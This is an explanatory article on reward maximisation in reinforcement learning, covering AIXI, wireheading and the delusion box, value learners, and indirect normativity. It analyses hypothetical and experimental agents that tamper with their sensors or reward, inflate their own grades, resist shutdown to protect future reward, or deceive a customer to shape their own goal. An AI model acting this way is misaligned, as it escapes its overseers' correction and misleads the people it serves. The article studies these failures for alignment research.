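# Avoiding reward maximisation as a reinforcement learning agent's terminal goal

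## What it means for an agent to want reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns what to do from a numerical score called the reward. The designers decide how the agent's actions are rewarded rather than specifying the right action for each situation, and the learning method makes actions that lead to high total reward more frequent. Researchers have built game players and robot controllers this way, and companies use it to train large language models.

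An agent wants reward, in the sense used here, if it picks its actions by the reward they will bring. This doesn't imply that it has feelings. Using reward to get a task done works as long as high reward and a well-done task go together. But a capable agent may find ways to raise its reward without doing the task, and an agent that wants reward has no reason to prefer the task. Researchers have proposed several designs that separate an agent's goal from the reward it receives, though they disagree about whether ordinary training produces agents that want reward at all.

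### The agent, its environment and its reward

*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes an agent and its environment interacting in cycles. In cycle $k$, the agent takes an action $a_k$, such as moving a limb. The environment then returns an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward $r_k$. Rewards can be rare. For example, a chess program might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. The agent's policy is the rule that maps what it has seen to what it does.

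Casual writing uses "reward" for several different things. For a cleaning robot with a camera, the reward signal is the number it receives at each step, such as 8. The reward function is the program that computes this number, here by counting dirty patches in the camera image. A utility function scores states or whole histories of the world, and an agent can use one to compare plans before it acts. For example, a utility function could give higher scores to states where more of the floor is clean, whether or not a camera is running.

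The intended reward function is the rule the owner wants rewards to follow. The implemented reward function is the program that actually runs, and it may differ from the intended one.

### AIXI, a planner built around its reward sum

The cleanest specimen of an agent that wants reward is a mathematical one. Hutter's AIXI is an idealised agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment and plans its whole life ahead. In simplified form, it chooses

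$$a_k = \arg\max_{a}\ \sum_{\text{futures}} P(\text{future} \mid \text{history}, a)\,\big[\,r_k + r_{k+1} + \dots + r_m\,\big]$$

where $m$ is the last cycle of its life. For each available action, AIXI lists every sequence of observations and rewards that could follow, adds up the rewards in each, weights each total by its probability and takes the action with the highest result. In the full formula the later actions come from the same rule, so averaging over what the environment might do alternates with picking the best reply, much as in a chess program's search.

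AIXI gets its probabilities by treating every computer program that could be generating its experience as a candidate environment. A program of $\ell$ bits starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so simple explanations count for more. A 10-bit program starts at 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program at about one in a million. AIXI learns only by dropping programs whose output conflicts with what has happened.

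No real computer can run AIXI exactly, because the calculation never finishes, although Hutter describes a scaled-down approximation that learned tic-tac-toe and Pac-Man without being given the rules. Researchers still use AIXI as a theoretical upper limit. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments under this weighting, though other agents may beat it in a particular environment.

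The square bracket contains only the rewards that AIXI will receive. It has no term for what the designers meant those rewards to indicate. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed replacing the bracket with a utility function that the agent learns, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows how AIXI-like agents can maximise a very general class of utility functions.

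### Terminal goals, instrumental goals and wireheading

An agent pursues a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve something else. A chess player guards the queen to win, and will give it up if that wins faster. Designers who reward useful intermediate steps can speed up learning, but they also blur the distinction between the two kinds of goal. In the central example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent whose reward is misspecified in this way loops forever at the intermediate step instead of going on to the goal.

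AIXI's terminal goal is to maximise its total reward, and it pursues anything else only as a means to that goal. An AIXI-like cleaning robot would clean because cleaning brings reward. A robot whose terminal goal was a clean floor would also clean, and an observer could watch both for years without telling them apart. Their behaviour would differ only when some action brought reward without a clean floor.

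Suppose a cleaning robot's reward function gives 10 points per step, minus one for each dirty patch in its camera image. Two stains never come out, so cleaning earns 8 points per step. Covering the lens with a cloth hides all the dirt and earns 10. Over 100 steps, cleaning earns 800 points and covering the lens earns 1,000, so a robot that wants reward covers the lens. If it is unsure whether the cloth will work, assigning probability $p$ to success and expecting 0 points from failure, it covers the lens once $10p > 8$, or $p > 0.8$. Learning more about its own camera makes the robot more likely to do this. A robot that ranked plans by the predicted state of the floor would see no benefit in covering the lens.

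This is wireheading, which means getting high reward by taking over the reward signal or its sensors instead of doing the task. The name goes back to a 1954 experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner, in which a rat pushed a bar that sent current through a wire into its brain's reward centre (Hibbard, 2013, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*). Reward hacking is the broader term for scoring well in an unintended way. A robot that spills dirt so that it can be rewarded again for sweeping it up is reward hacking but not wireheading, because it doesn't tamper with the camera or the scoring program.

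### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) generalises the example of the cloth over the lens. Its model places a delusion box, a device the agent can program, between the agent and the world. Each of the agent's actions consists of an ordinary action in the world and a program $d$ that can rewrite the world's output before the agent observes it. At the start, $d$ changes nothing.

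A reinforcement learning agent that knows of the box will set $d$ to output the maximum reward, 1, at every step. The argument is a comparison of bounds. Let $P$ be the agent's probability that the box exists and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects from honest work if it does. Using the box is worth at least $P \cdot 1$. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)\cdot 1$, which generously assumes perfect reward in every world without a box. The first exceeds the second once

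$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

With honest work worth 0.8, the cleaning robot's figure on this scale, the agent switches no later than $P \approx 0.83$.

Agents with goals other than reward can also end up faking their observations. Ring and Orseau applied the same reasoning to an agent whose fixed goal is a pattern in its observations, and to one that scores points for predicting its next observation. Both use the box, the first to show itself the goal pattern and the second to feed itself a sequence it can predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge of its environment avoids constant use, because observations it made itself would teach it nothing about the world outside. Replacing reward with another goal is therefore not enough if that goal is still a function of what the agent observes, because the agent can still achieve it by faking those observations.

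A wireheaded agent may still be dangerous. Hutter compared wireheading to taking drugs and thought an AIXI robot would probably not do it, since dying early would make its long-run reward small. He cited Ring and Orseau's result as a reason for doubt. His reasoning applies to drugs that damage the user, but an agent can use the delusion box without damaging itself. It can overwrite its reward and leave its other observations unchanged, so it keeps its view of the world and its ability to plan.

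An agent that wants reward also has a reason to plan ahead. The bracketed sum in AIXI's equation includes future rewards, and the cleaning robot's future rewards depend on the cloth staying over its lens and the power staying on. With 1,000 steps left, keeping the lens covered would earn the robot 10,000 points. A 5 per cent chance that the owner will soon switch it off for good lowers that expected total by 500 points, which is 50 steps of reward. The robot therefore gains if it can prevent the shutdown by giving up fewer than 50 steps of reward.

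Ring and Orseau made the point in a second model, where the environment can rewrite the agent's code. In the case they analysed, the only possible change replaces the agent with a "simpleton" program that makes the box output zero forever. The agent then receives full reward exactly when its code is intact. An agent whose only task is to survive is scored the same way, so the best behaviour for the two is identical. The proof assumes that the agent already knows its environment and that the world contains only this threat. Ring and Orseau mostly call their results "statements" and "arguments", and the extension to learning agents is a conjecture, though a reasonable one.

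### Two senses of "reward maximiser"

Real agents seldom resemble AIXI, and a small experiment shows how much that matters. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a grid world. Besides the task reward, the agents earned reward for relieving built-in needs, such as the need to see new views. In some runs, they could also take an action that reset these needs. Agents with that action solved the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

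This looks like wireheading as Ring and Orseau describe it, except that the agents tampered with their reward and ended up with less of it than they could have had. Relief from needs could never earn an agent more than 0.75 points per episode, and on all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, some route that solved the task earned more. A planner like AIXI would have pressed the button once or twice and then gone to the goal, but the trained agents' choices stayed close to random.

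The term "reward maximiser" can describe two kinds of agent. AIXI uses predicted reward to make decisions: it computes how much reward each action will bring and chooses the action with the most. In most modern training, reward is instead used to adjust the policy. An algorithm such as PPO lets a neural network act, records the rewards, and changes the network's parameters so that actions followed by high reward become more probable. After training, the network can run without receiving any reward. The definition of the training procedure does not determine whether the network contains anything like a prediction of reward.

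Turner's influential essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) is based on this distinction. Turner accepts that AIXI explicitly maximises reward but denies that trained policies must do so. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. This test concerns behaviour, so an agent could meet it without explicitly representing reward.

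Suppose two cleaning robots are trained with no cloth within reach. One learns to predict its score and act on that prediction, while the other learns to head for dirt. Both earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour either. But only the first will pick up a cloth if it later finds one and works out that using it would raise its score.

Evidence from training can be hard to sort into one sense or the other. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), Africa and Ting let language models grade their own answers and used the grades as the reward. The grades climbed almost to the maximum while accuracy stayed low. When the prompts were the same but the reward was computed from the correct answers, reward and accuracy kept moving together. Control over the reward channel thus caused much of the inflation. But the models could have inflated their grades either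 because they predicted the reward and sought it, or because training had merely strengthened a habit of writing high grades.

### The reward hypothesis

The standard justification for building agents around a single number is the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, a founder of the field. According to this hypothesis, everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a received numerical signal. If that is right, a designer loses nothing by specifying a goal as a reward.

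Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when it holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles over histories, and ask when a reward that depends only on the latest step can reproduce them. The preferences must satisfy five axioms. Four come from the classical theory of expected utility:

- Completeness: for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
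- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: if A is better than B, a coin flip between A and C is better than the same flip between B and C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

The fifth concerns time. Putting the same experience before each of two futures may weaken the preference between them, but only by a factor that depends on that experience.

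Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that every worthwhile goal can be expressed as a reward function. Their main example concerns completeness, the assumption that any two outcomes can be compared. Some philosophers hold that happiness and justice cannot be measured against each other, and the same may be true of a walk on the beach and a breakfast, but a reward function has to assign a number to each. Goals that involve risk are also a problem, as are goals with several separate objectives, some of which can be expressed by a list of rewards but not by a single reward.

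An example from Bowling and colleagues shows how reward can fail to express a risk-sensitive goal. An agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation in its total strongly enough, its best choice is the number it did not receive, so that the total is always 1. No reward that ignores the past can make that choice optimal. Some failures of this type are easy to fix by adding the relevant part of the past to what the agent observes. The same fix works for one of the inexpressible tasks in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), where an agent must take different actions in two situations but may choose which action goes with which situation. It does not work for incomparable values, and Abel and colleagues recommend keeping reward as one of several ways to express goals.

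These doubts don't apply to the cleaning robot, whose owner has an ordinary goal that could well satisfy all five axioms. The robot's problem comes from a different point in Bowling and colleagues' treatment of designers, which is that when the preferences belong to a designer, the reward function that captures them takes the designer's observations as its input. Here the owner sees the floor, while the program on the robot gets the camera image. Once the cloth is over the lens, a reward function that expresses the owner's goal still exists, but the robot no longer receives its output.

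## Dewey's value learners

Daniel Dewey presented *Learning What to Value* at a 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence. An agent like AIXI may learn to serve people because doing so brings it reward, but only as an instrumental goal. Dewey expected the agent to drop this goal once it was capable enough to get its rewards some other way. He kept AIXI's planning method but changed the agent's objective in two steps.

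### From a reward sum to a pool of utility functions

The first step removes the reward sum. Let $h$ stand for a complete interaction history, meaning every action and observation from the agent's first cycle to its last. Dewey's new agent, the observation-utility maximiser, chooses

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a}\ \sum_{h} P(h \mid \text{history so far}, a)\; U(h)$$

where $U$ is a utility function that the designers fix in advance. As in the simplified AIXI formula, later actions come from the same rule. $U$ scores the whole history, so it can take account of what the agent did as well as what it saw, and the history need not contain any rewards.

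The designers have to write $U$ before the agent starts. This is easy for chess, but *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) points out that it may be very hard for a goal like making people happy. It may be even harder if $U$ has to take as input the internal states of a neural network that nobody can read.

Dewey's second step therefore replaces the single function with a pool of candidates. The resulting agent is a value learner:

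$$a_k = \arg\max_{a}\ \sum_{h} P_1(h \mid \text{history so far}, a)\ \sum_{U} P_2(U \mid h)\; U(h)$$

$P_1$ predicts histories, as before. $P_2(U \mid h)$ is the probability that $U$ is the right utility function, given the history $h$. If one candidate gives a history 10 points and another gives it 2, and their probabilities given that history are 0.75 and 0.25, then the history is worth $0.75 \times 10 + 0.25 \times 2 = 8$. The designers no longer have to know the right utility function, but they must supply the pool of candidates and $P_2$, which amounts to telling the agent what counts as evidence about its goal.

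$P_2$ depends on the complete future history, including things the agent hasn't seen yet. A forum post on Dewey's design, *Value learners & wireheading*, explains why with the example of a drone that delivers a sandwich. The customer is at home or at work, and the drone initially considers the two equally likely. One utility function gives a point for delivery to the home and the other gives a point for delivery to the workplace. The customer's location determines which function is right, and the drone can find out where the customer is by losing a small fraction of a point, say 0.1.

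Under Dewey's rule, the drone scores each future with the beliefs about the two functions that it would hold in that future. If it checks first, it will know the right function and deliver to the matching address, which is worth $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$. Flying straight to either address is worth only 0.5, so the drone checks. If it instead judged every plan by its present beliefs, delivery to either address would be worth 0.5, whatever it had learned on the way. Checking first would then be worth only $0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$, so the drone wouldn't check.

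The post also notes that the inner sum in Dewey's second formula, $\sum_U P_2(U \mid h)\,U(h)$, is itself a utility function over histories, because it takes a history and returns a number. Every value learner is therefore an observation-utility maximiser with a complicated $U$. The pool is another way for designers to write down the goal, and anything that holds for all observation-utility maximisers also holds for value learners.

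### Why the agent should leave itself alone

Dewey argues that a cleaning robot of his first kind would not rewrite its own utility function to give every history the maximum score, even if it could. The robot would evaluate this plan with its current utility function, which gives low scores to histories with dirty floors, and after the rewrite it would have no reason to clean. The high score it would later give its own situation doesn't affect the decision. The same argument applies to editing its memories. The exception is a utility function that directly values self-alteration, which a designer would have to write on purpose or by a bad mistake.

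Sensor tampering is harder to handle, because $U$ depends only on the history. Dewey requires a well-designed $U$ to account for the sensors' reliability. Putting a cloth over the lens is an action, so it appears in the history, and from then on $U$ should give the spotless images no weight. If the floor would have five dirty patches on average after the robot covered the lens, $U$ should score those steps at 5 points each, compared with 8 for cleaning with the lens uncovered.

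But this leaves nearly all of the problem to the designers. A utility function that just counted dirty patches in the recorded images would give the cloth 10 points per step, and an agent maximising it would still fit Dewey's definition. The utility function of Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent likewise depended only on observations. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) instead computes utility from the agent's learned model of the world.

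Some kinds of tampering would show up less plainly in the history. A robot might drive down a dusty corridor and coat its lens, and the history would show only an ordinary movement. $U$ would have to treat the images after that movement as unreliable, and handle every other such case. Dewey's argument about sensors works only if the designers have already found a way to distinguish a clean floor from a faked one using the history, whereas his argument about self-modification doesn't require this.

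### The 2011 dispute

Dewey circulated a draft before the conference, and several readers objected that his agents were still reward maximisers under a new name. The draft called the agents O-maximisers and had them score outcomes inferred from the history, but these differences from the published paper do not affect the objections.

Curt Welch argued in a Usenet thread that any real O-maximiser must contain hardware that computes expected value. Tim Tyler, who wrote about machine intelligence online, had started the thread on 25 April 2011 under the chapter's title, *Learning What to Value*. In Welch's view, an engineer can regard the O-maximiser as two machines, one that computes values and another that picks actions to maximise the first machine's output. The first machine is then a rewarder, and Dewey himself had argued that a sufficiently intelligent agent will take control of its rewarder.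 Welch added that it doesn't matter whether anyone calls this hardware part of the agent or part of the environment, since the agent can modify it either way.

Dewey replied that his agent tries to bring about futures that score highly on its current utility function, not futures in which it will assign high utility. Suppose that, in Welch's two-machine example, the plan is to rewire the value calculator so that it always outputs 1,000. The calculator is not yet rewired when it evaluates this plan, so it gives a low number to the predicted result, a dirty floor and a robot that no longer cleans. The action-picker chooses the plan with the highest number and so rejects this one. Welch's conclusion would follow only if the action-picker itself predicted the calculator's later output and tried to raise it.

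Dewey is therefore right about an agent that plans as his formula prescribes, but Welch didn't expect anyone to build one. He thought that planning by simulating whole futures was hopeless in a complicated world, and that real machines would learn from past rewards which actions tend to bring reward. His example was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that learned from its wins and losses to estimate the chance of winning from any position. If a machine like that learns from its value calculator's output and stumbles on an action that inflates the output, learning will strengthen that action, so Welch's worry is justified for this sort of machine.

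Tyler thought such systems would probably wirehead unless their designers took special care, but he saw an advantage in having the goal inside the agent, where designers can specify it directly. An agent with an outside critic has to reconstruct the goal from a signal. He gave an example in which a utility function ranks one action highest while the record of past rewards favours another. Welch answered that designers choose the rewards as well, and could have rewarded the first action. That is true as long as the designers control what the agent receives, but a wireheading agent has taken that control from them.

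Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin, stated the objection mathematically. For any of Dewey's agents, he defined a reward that is zero until the last cycle, when it equals the expected utility of the whole history. An agent that maximises this reward behaves exactly like the original. Hibbard asked whether Dewey's own agents must then show the bad behaviour Dewey had attributed to reward maximisers. Dewey replied that rewards in this framework come from the environment, as part of what the agent observes, so an agent whose reward Hibbard had defined by a formula was not a reward maximiser.

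Hibbard's equivalence is correct, but his conclusion doesn't follow from it. AIXI has a reason to tamper because some actions change the number that reaches it. The reward in Hibbard's construction is a fixed function of the history, not a signal the agent receives, so nothing the agent does to its hardware changes that function. If an engineer built a device to compute the function and send the result to the agent, the reward would become an ordinary one, and the agent would have a device to tamper with.

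Hibbard later agreed with Dewey about self-modification. *Model-based Utility Functions* considers an agent that chooses at every step both an action and the policy it will follow from then on, and proves that the agent will never change its policy. Its current policy already picks the best option after every possible history, so no other policy can do better. The proof assumes that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, that the environment can neither read nor alter its program, and that it changes policy only for a strict gain. It also assumes that the agent scores every future with its present utility function. This is Dewey's premise, and the proof gives no new reason to accept it.

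Tyler's own objection was that the two kinds of agent are equally flexible. Dewey's draft contained a proof that every agent is an O-maximiser. For any agent $A$, let $U$ be 1 if every action in the history is the one $A$ would have taken, and 0 otherwise. An agent maximising this $U$ behaves just like $A$. Tyler replied that designers who controlled a reward learner's rewards, and could give it false memories from before it was switched on, could get it to produce any finite sequence of actions in response to any finite run of observations, provided the actions didn't destroy it. He therefore saw no reason to expect characteristic differences in behaviour. Dewey accepted that his argument needed strengthening.

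Tyler was right that we can predict nothing about an agent from the label "O-maximiser". He could have added that if $U(h)$ is the sum of the rewards recorded in $h$, the observation-utility maximiser is AIXI, which wireheads. Reward maximisers are thus one kind of observation-utility maximiser, and Dewey's contribution was to let designers choose a different kind. On rereading the draft, Tyler guessed that Dewey would defend it similarly, by saying that if any agents can avoid wireheading, O-maximisers can. Tyler's own recipe gives designers much less, because they would have to supply memories for every situation they cared about, and in any they forgot, the agent would still choose actions by predicted reward.

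### AIXI with an arbitrary utility function

Several researchers later proposed other utility functions for AIXI, mostly one at a time. In December 2025, Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter gave a general treatment in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Dewey's agent has a last cycle, so each history it compares is finite and has a score. Wyeth and Hutter also allow infinite histories, and some utility functions then have no best policy.

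Wyeth and Hutter give the example of an action that yields utility $1 - 1/t$ the first time the agent takes it, at step $t$, and nothing afterwards. Taking it at step 10 yields 0.9, and taking it at step 100 yields 0.99. Waiting one more step is always better, but waiting forever yields nothing, so no policy is optimal. To rule out such cases, they require the utility function to be continuous, which means that a long enough initial part of a history must determine its utility to any desired precision. They show that an optimal policy then exists.

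This continuity condition restricts value learners that never stop. If evidence that reverses the agent's view of the right utility function could appear at any time, no finite beginning determines a history's value. Continuity then fails unless the design makes later changes matter less and less.

The other complication is that some of the programs AIXI considers as candidate environments stop producing output after a while, and no algorithm can exclude them all. The agent's probabilities for what comes next may therefore add up to less than 1. The missing probability is usually interpreted as the chance that the agent dies, so designers have to decide how good it is for a history to end there. Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is just as natural to treat it as ignorance about what happens next. Under that interpretation, they value a policy by its expected utility when the missing probability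 is assigned in the least favourable way.

Whether the end of a history means death or ignorance can change what the agent does. In another of their examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives 2, but half the time the history ends before the reward arrives. Rewards at successive steps are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so always taking the safe action is worth 1. If the end of the history means death, always taking the risky action is worth 2/3, and the agent chooses the safe one. If it means ignorance, the agent assumes the worst possible continuation, which is a reward of 1 at every step because the example contains no lower reward. Always taking the risky action is then worth 4/3, and the agent prefers it. The two readings agree when zero is a possible reward and no reward is negative.

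Wyeth and Hutter found that the ignorance reading has a technical advantage. Under it, for a broad class of utility functions, a program can approximate an agent's value ever more closely from below, which is not true in general under the death reading. They see no strong argument for the death reading, but admit that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. They also think alignment may need a utility function that users can specify, though their mathematics starts from a given function and doesn't help users find the right one.

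### Whether a value learner can choose its own goal

Unlike an agent with a simple fixed goal, a value learner might try to influence which utility function turns out to be right, since its score would be higher with one that is easy to satisfy. Dewey responded to this problem in a footnote, claiming that an agent cannot purposely shift its belief about its own goal if that belief obeys the laws of probability.

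The footnote rests on an identity. For any action $a$,

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid a)\, P(U \mid h) = P(U \mid a).$$

The left side is the average of the beliefs the agent might end up with, weighted by their probabilities. It equals the belief the agent holds when it chooses the action. If the sandwich drone looks at the customer's calendar, it has an even chance of becoming certain of "home" and an even chance of becoming certain of "work". Its average belief in "home" is therefore 0.5, the same as before it looked. If the drone types "home" into the calendar itself, reading the entry doesn't change its belief, because it knows where the entry came from.

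The identity is sound, but Dewey's conclusion also requires the agent to use the same beliefs to predict evidence and to interpret it. His formula doesn't guarantee this, because $P_1$ and $P_2$ are separate and the designers write $P_2$. If they wrote a rule that a calendar entry reading "home" always supports the home function, the agent could gain support for that function by forging the entry.

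Everitt and Hutter describe a chess-playing agent that learns its utility function from rewards of −1, 0 or 1. The agent gives probability 2/3 to a function that scores a loss at −1, which is the true one, and 1/3 to a function that scores a loss at +1. Both score a neutral position at 0. Under its initial beliefs, losing is worth $-2/3 + 1/3 = -1/3$, so the agent should avoid it. But it can lose on purpose and rig its reward sensor to read 1. Because it knows about the rigging, it predicts this reading with certainty, yet it interprets the reading as if it were genuine. Only the second function gives 1 for a loss, so the agent expects its probability for that function to rise from 1/3 to 1, and it values the plan at 1.

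Everitt and Hutter prove that the identity holds for any action after which the agent's predictive and interpretive beliefs agree on the probability of each reward. Unless their agent is restricted to such actions, it becomes a plain reward maximiser.

Dewey's conclusion also holds only if the right utility function is independent of the agent's actions. The right-hand side of the identity, $P(U \mid a)$, can differ between actions. The drone's right function depends on where the customer is. If delivering to the home is easier, the drone could phone the customer at work with a false report of a burst pipe. The customer goes home, and the drone correctly concludes that the home function is now the right one. The drone has thus chosen its own goal without violating probability theory. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) analyses agents that can influence their own learning in this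 way.

So the footnote is true of an agent that gathers evidence about a fixed fact and interprets it honestly. It fails in the case designers care about most, where the agent can influence the people who supply the evidence or determine the fact. *Value learners & wireheading* proposes testing for this problem by working out whether the agent would gain by pressing a magic button that rewrites human brains. The post applies the test to a program that flags pictures of the digit 9 and learns its utility function from human corrections. If the program scores actions by the function it will have after future corrections, it can gain by pressing the button, even though its only job is to sort pictures.

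Nobody can run Dewey's rule exactly. An obvious shortcut is to look only $N$ steps ahead, but this gives the agent a reason to interfere with its own later planning. With $N = 3$, an agent at step 0 cares about steps 1 to 3, but at step 1 it will care about steps 2 to 4 and may give up something at step 3 to gain at step 4. The agent at step 0 would therefore prefer its later self to look only two steps ahead, and then one. Hibbard's proof that agents won't change their policies assumes a constant discount rate, so it doesn't cover an agent with a moving cut-off.

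### The easy and the hard problem of wireheading

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, divides wireheading into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem arises when designers put a utility function in a box that sends rewards to a reinforcement learning agent. The agent learns to predict the box's output and plans to raise it, which may mean modifying the box. Demski proposes the same solution as Dewey, which is for the agent to use the box to evaluate the futures it imagines, so the current box also evaluates any plan to modify it. He compares this change to the difference between using a word and mentioning it. The resulting agent, an observation-utility maximiser, pursues the function the box contains now, rather than whatever function it will contain, as a reward maximiser does.

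Welch and Hibbard were arguing about the easy problem, and Dewey had the stronger argument for an agent that really plans this way. The hard problem arises when the designers have no utility function to give the agent. For instance, they may want the agent to satisfy a human without giving it a reason to manipulate the human into being easy to satisfy. Demski doubts that Dewey's pool of utility functions is enough for this, or at least finds it unclear how designers should set up the agent's uncertainty. The drone in the burst pipe example is uncertain about its goal and learns about it from the world, as Dewey intended, but it still has a reason to deceive the customer.

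Demski thinks the same division applies to fake observations. If the agent's model of the world includes the delusion box, a utility function based on that model will assign no value to what the box displays. But no model of the real world is perfect, and an agent might fool itself in some way that its model leaves out.

An agent can face the hard problem even when its designers have written down its exact utility function. If the function is too difficult to compute, as a full account of human judgement might be, the agent has to estimate the function's output. The agent's own decisions may then be correlated with that output, which gives the agent back some control over what its goal turns out to be.

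## Indirect normativity, or defining the goal by idealised reflection

A person can tell a helper to do whatever they would ask for after years of careful thought, even if they cannot yet say what that would be. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this approach to AI design indirect normativity. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Dewey's value learner also starts out unsure of its goal, but Dewey left the designers to decide what makes a utility function the right one. Indirect normativity defines the right one as whatever a hypothetical process of reflection would produce.

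Bostrom discusses the idea in chapters 12 and 13 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 21*, a reading group's guide to part of chapter 12, lists three ways to define the AI's goal without stating it. In the first, the AI cares about whatever concept people have in mind when they use a certain word. In the second, the Hail Mary, it adopts the values of other AIs elsewhere in the universe. *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) offers this as a fallback in case better solutions prove too difficult to implement. Its obvious weakness is that if every civilisation relies on it, no AI anywhere has values to copy. The third definition comes from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who built on an older proposal about what it means to help someone, from Eliezer Yudkowsky's school of thought.

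### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, unaware that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but disappoint him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. A helper can find Fred's volition by asking what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

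Working out a person's volition is easiest when they are only missing facts. Suppose instead that Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but believes he is doing it to protect other people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing. If the helper imagines Fred as the person he wishes he were, with less hatred, that Fred is horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky would therefore leave the killing out of Fred's volition.

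An AI built on this idea would extrapolate the wishes of everyone alive, including how people would influence one another, and act where the results agree. Yudkowsky proposed giving an extrapolated wish less weight if it is hard to predict, contradicts itself, or would be hard for the person's present self to understand. The strength and clarity of a preference would count as well as the number of people who hold it, so a weak and confused preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10 per cent. Preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably attach huge value to cheesecake for reasons nobody can grasp today, the AI shouldn't fill the world with cheesecake, but it should probably stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Before finishing the essay, Yudkowsky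 came to doubt that most of these rules belonged in the AI's first program.

He wanted that first program to govern only temporarily. Its main job is to work out what people would want to replace it with, which might be a better way of extrapolating volition, or no AI at all. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should ask a programmer or shut down.

Yudkowsky wanted to get away from reward, among other things. He warned that an AI whose permanent goal is a reward button might fill the solar system with ever-larger stored numbers representing its total reward. But his essay doesn't provide a program to replace the button. In his example, the AI does "something complicated" to get from Fred's brain state to Fred's volition.

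### How Christiano made the idea precise

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to fill this gap with a definition exact enough to serve as a goal. The definition starts with a real person, whom engineers record in high detail, and refers to the simplest program that matches the recordings. "Simplest" can have the same meaning as in AIXI, which gives shorter programs more weight. Once the recordings and the rule for comparing programs are fixed, the definition refers to that program even if nobody ever finds it, just as "the shortest path from here to the station" refers to a path even if nobody has measured it.

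The definition next describes a setting in which the person has an enormous amount of computing power and can make virtual copies of themselves. One copy might spend a lifetime on moral philosophy while others check its arguments, run experiments or design better tools for thinking, and the work could go on for centuries. All of this is hypothetical, describing what the program would do if someone ran it with those inputs.

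At the end, the person writes down a utility function $U$, and the AI's goal is to maximise that function. If $w$ stands for a way the world could turn out, the AI chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\ \sum_{U} P(\text{the reflection ends in } U)\ \sum_{w} P(w \mid a)\; U(w).$$

Neither the AI nor its designers can run centuries of thought on an enormous computer, so the AI has to estimate the result. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a 2023 blog post, compares $U$ to the number of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$. One line of text defines that number completely, yet nobody will ever find it by counting. Mathematicians still know from a standard theorem that about one in every $8.8 \times 10^{29}$ numbers below the limit is prime, but they can only guess whether the count is odd or even, with a 50% chance of being right. Knowledge of $U$ would be just as uneven. The AI might be almost certain that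 the person would condemn mass murder but have little idea what they would conclude about insects.

Suppose the AI could drain a wetland to build houses. It thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the person would end up with a utility function that scores this at +10, and a 10 per cent chance of one that scores it at −200. Leaving the wetland alone scores 0 on both. Draining it has an expected score of $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 200 = -11$, so the AI would leave it alone if it had to decide now. Like the sandwich drone, it would first give up a small amount, say 1 point, to find out which function is right, which raises the expected score to $0.9 \times 10 - 1 = 8$. It could learn more by studying people or asking them, since living people's opinions are evidence about what the hypothetical person would conclude.

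### What happens to reward

A goal defined by idealised reflection doesn't refer to anything the AI receives. A cleaning robot with such a goal gains nothing by covering its lens, because doing so doesn't change what a person would conclude about clean floors after centuries of thought. The robot might still use its owner's honest praise as evidence of what that conclusion would be.

The construction also helps with a problem that Dewey's design left open, in which the sandwich drone chose its own goal by luring the customer home. Christiano's person depends on recordings that engineers made before the AI started. Even if the AI lies to the living human, drugs them or locks them up, the simplest program that matches the old recordings stays the same. But if the person concludes that the AI should do whatever living people ask at the time, the AI may again gain by influencing what they ask.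 The person would have to foresee this and write a $U$ that penalises such influence.

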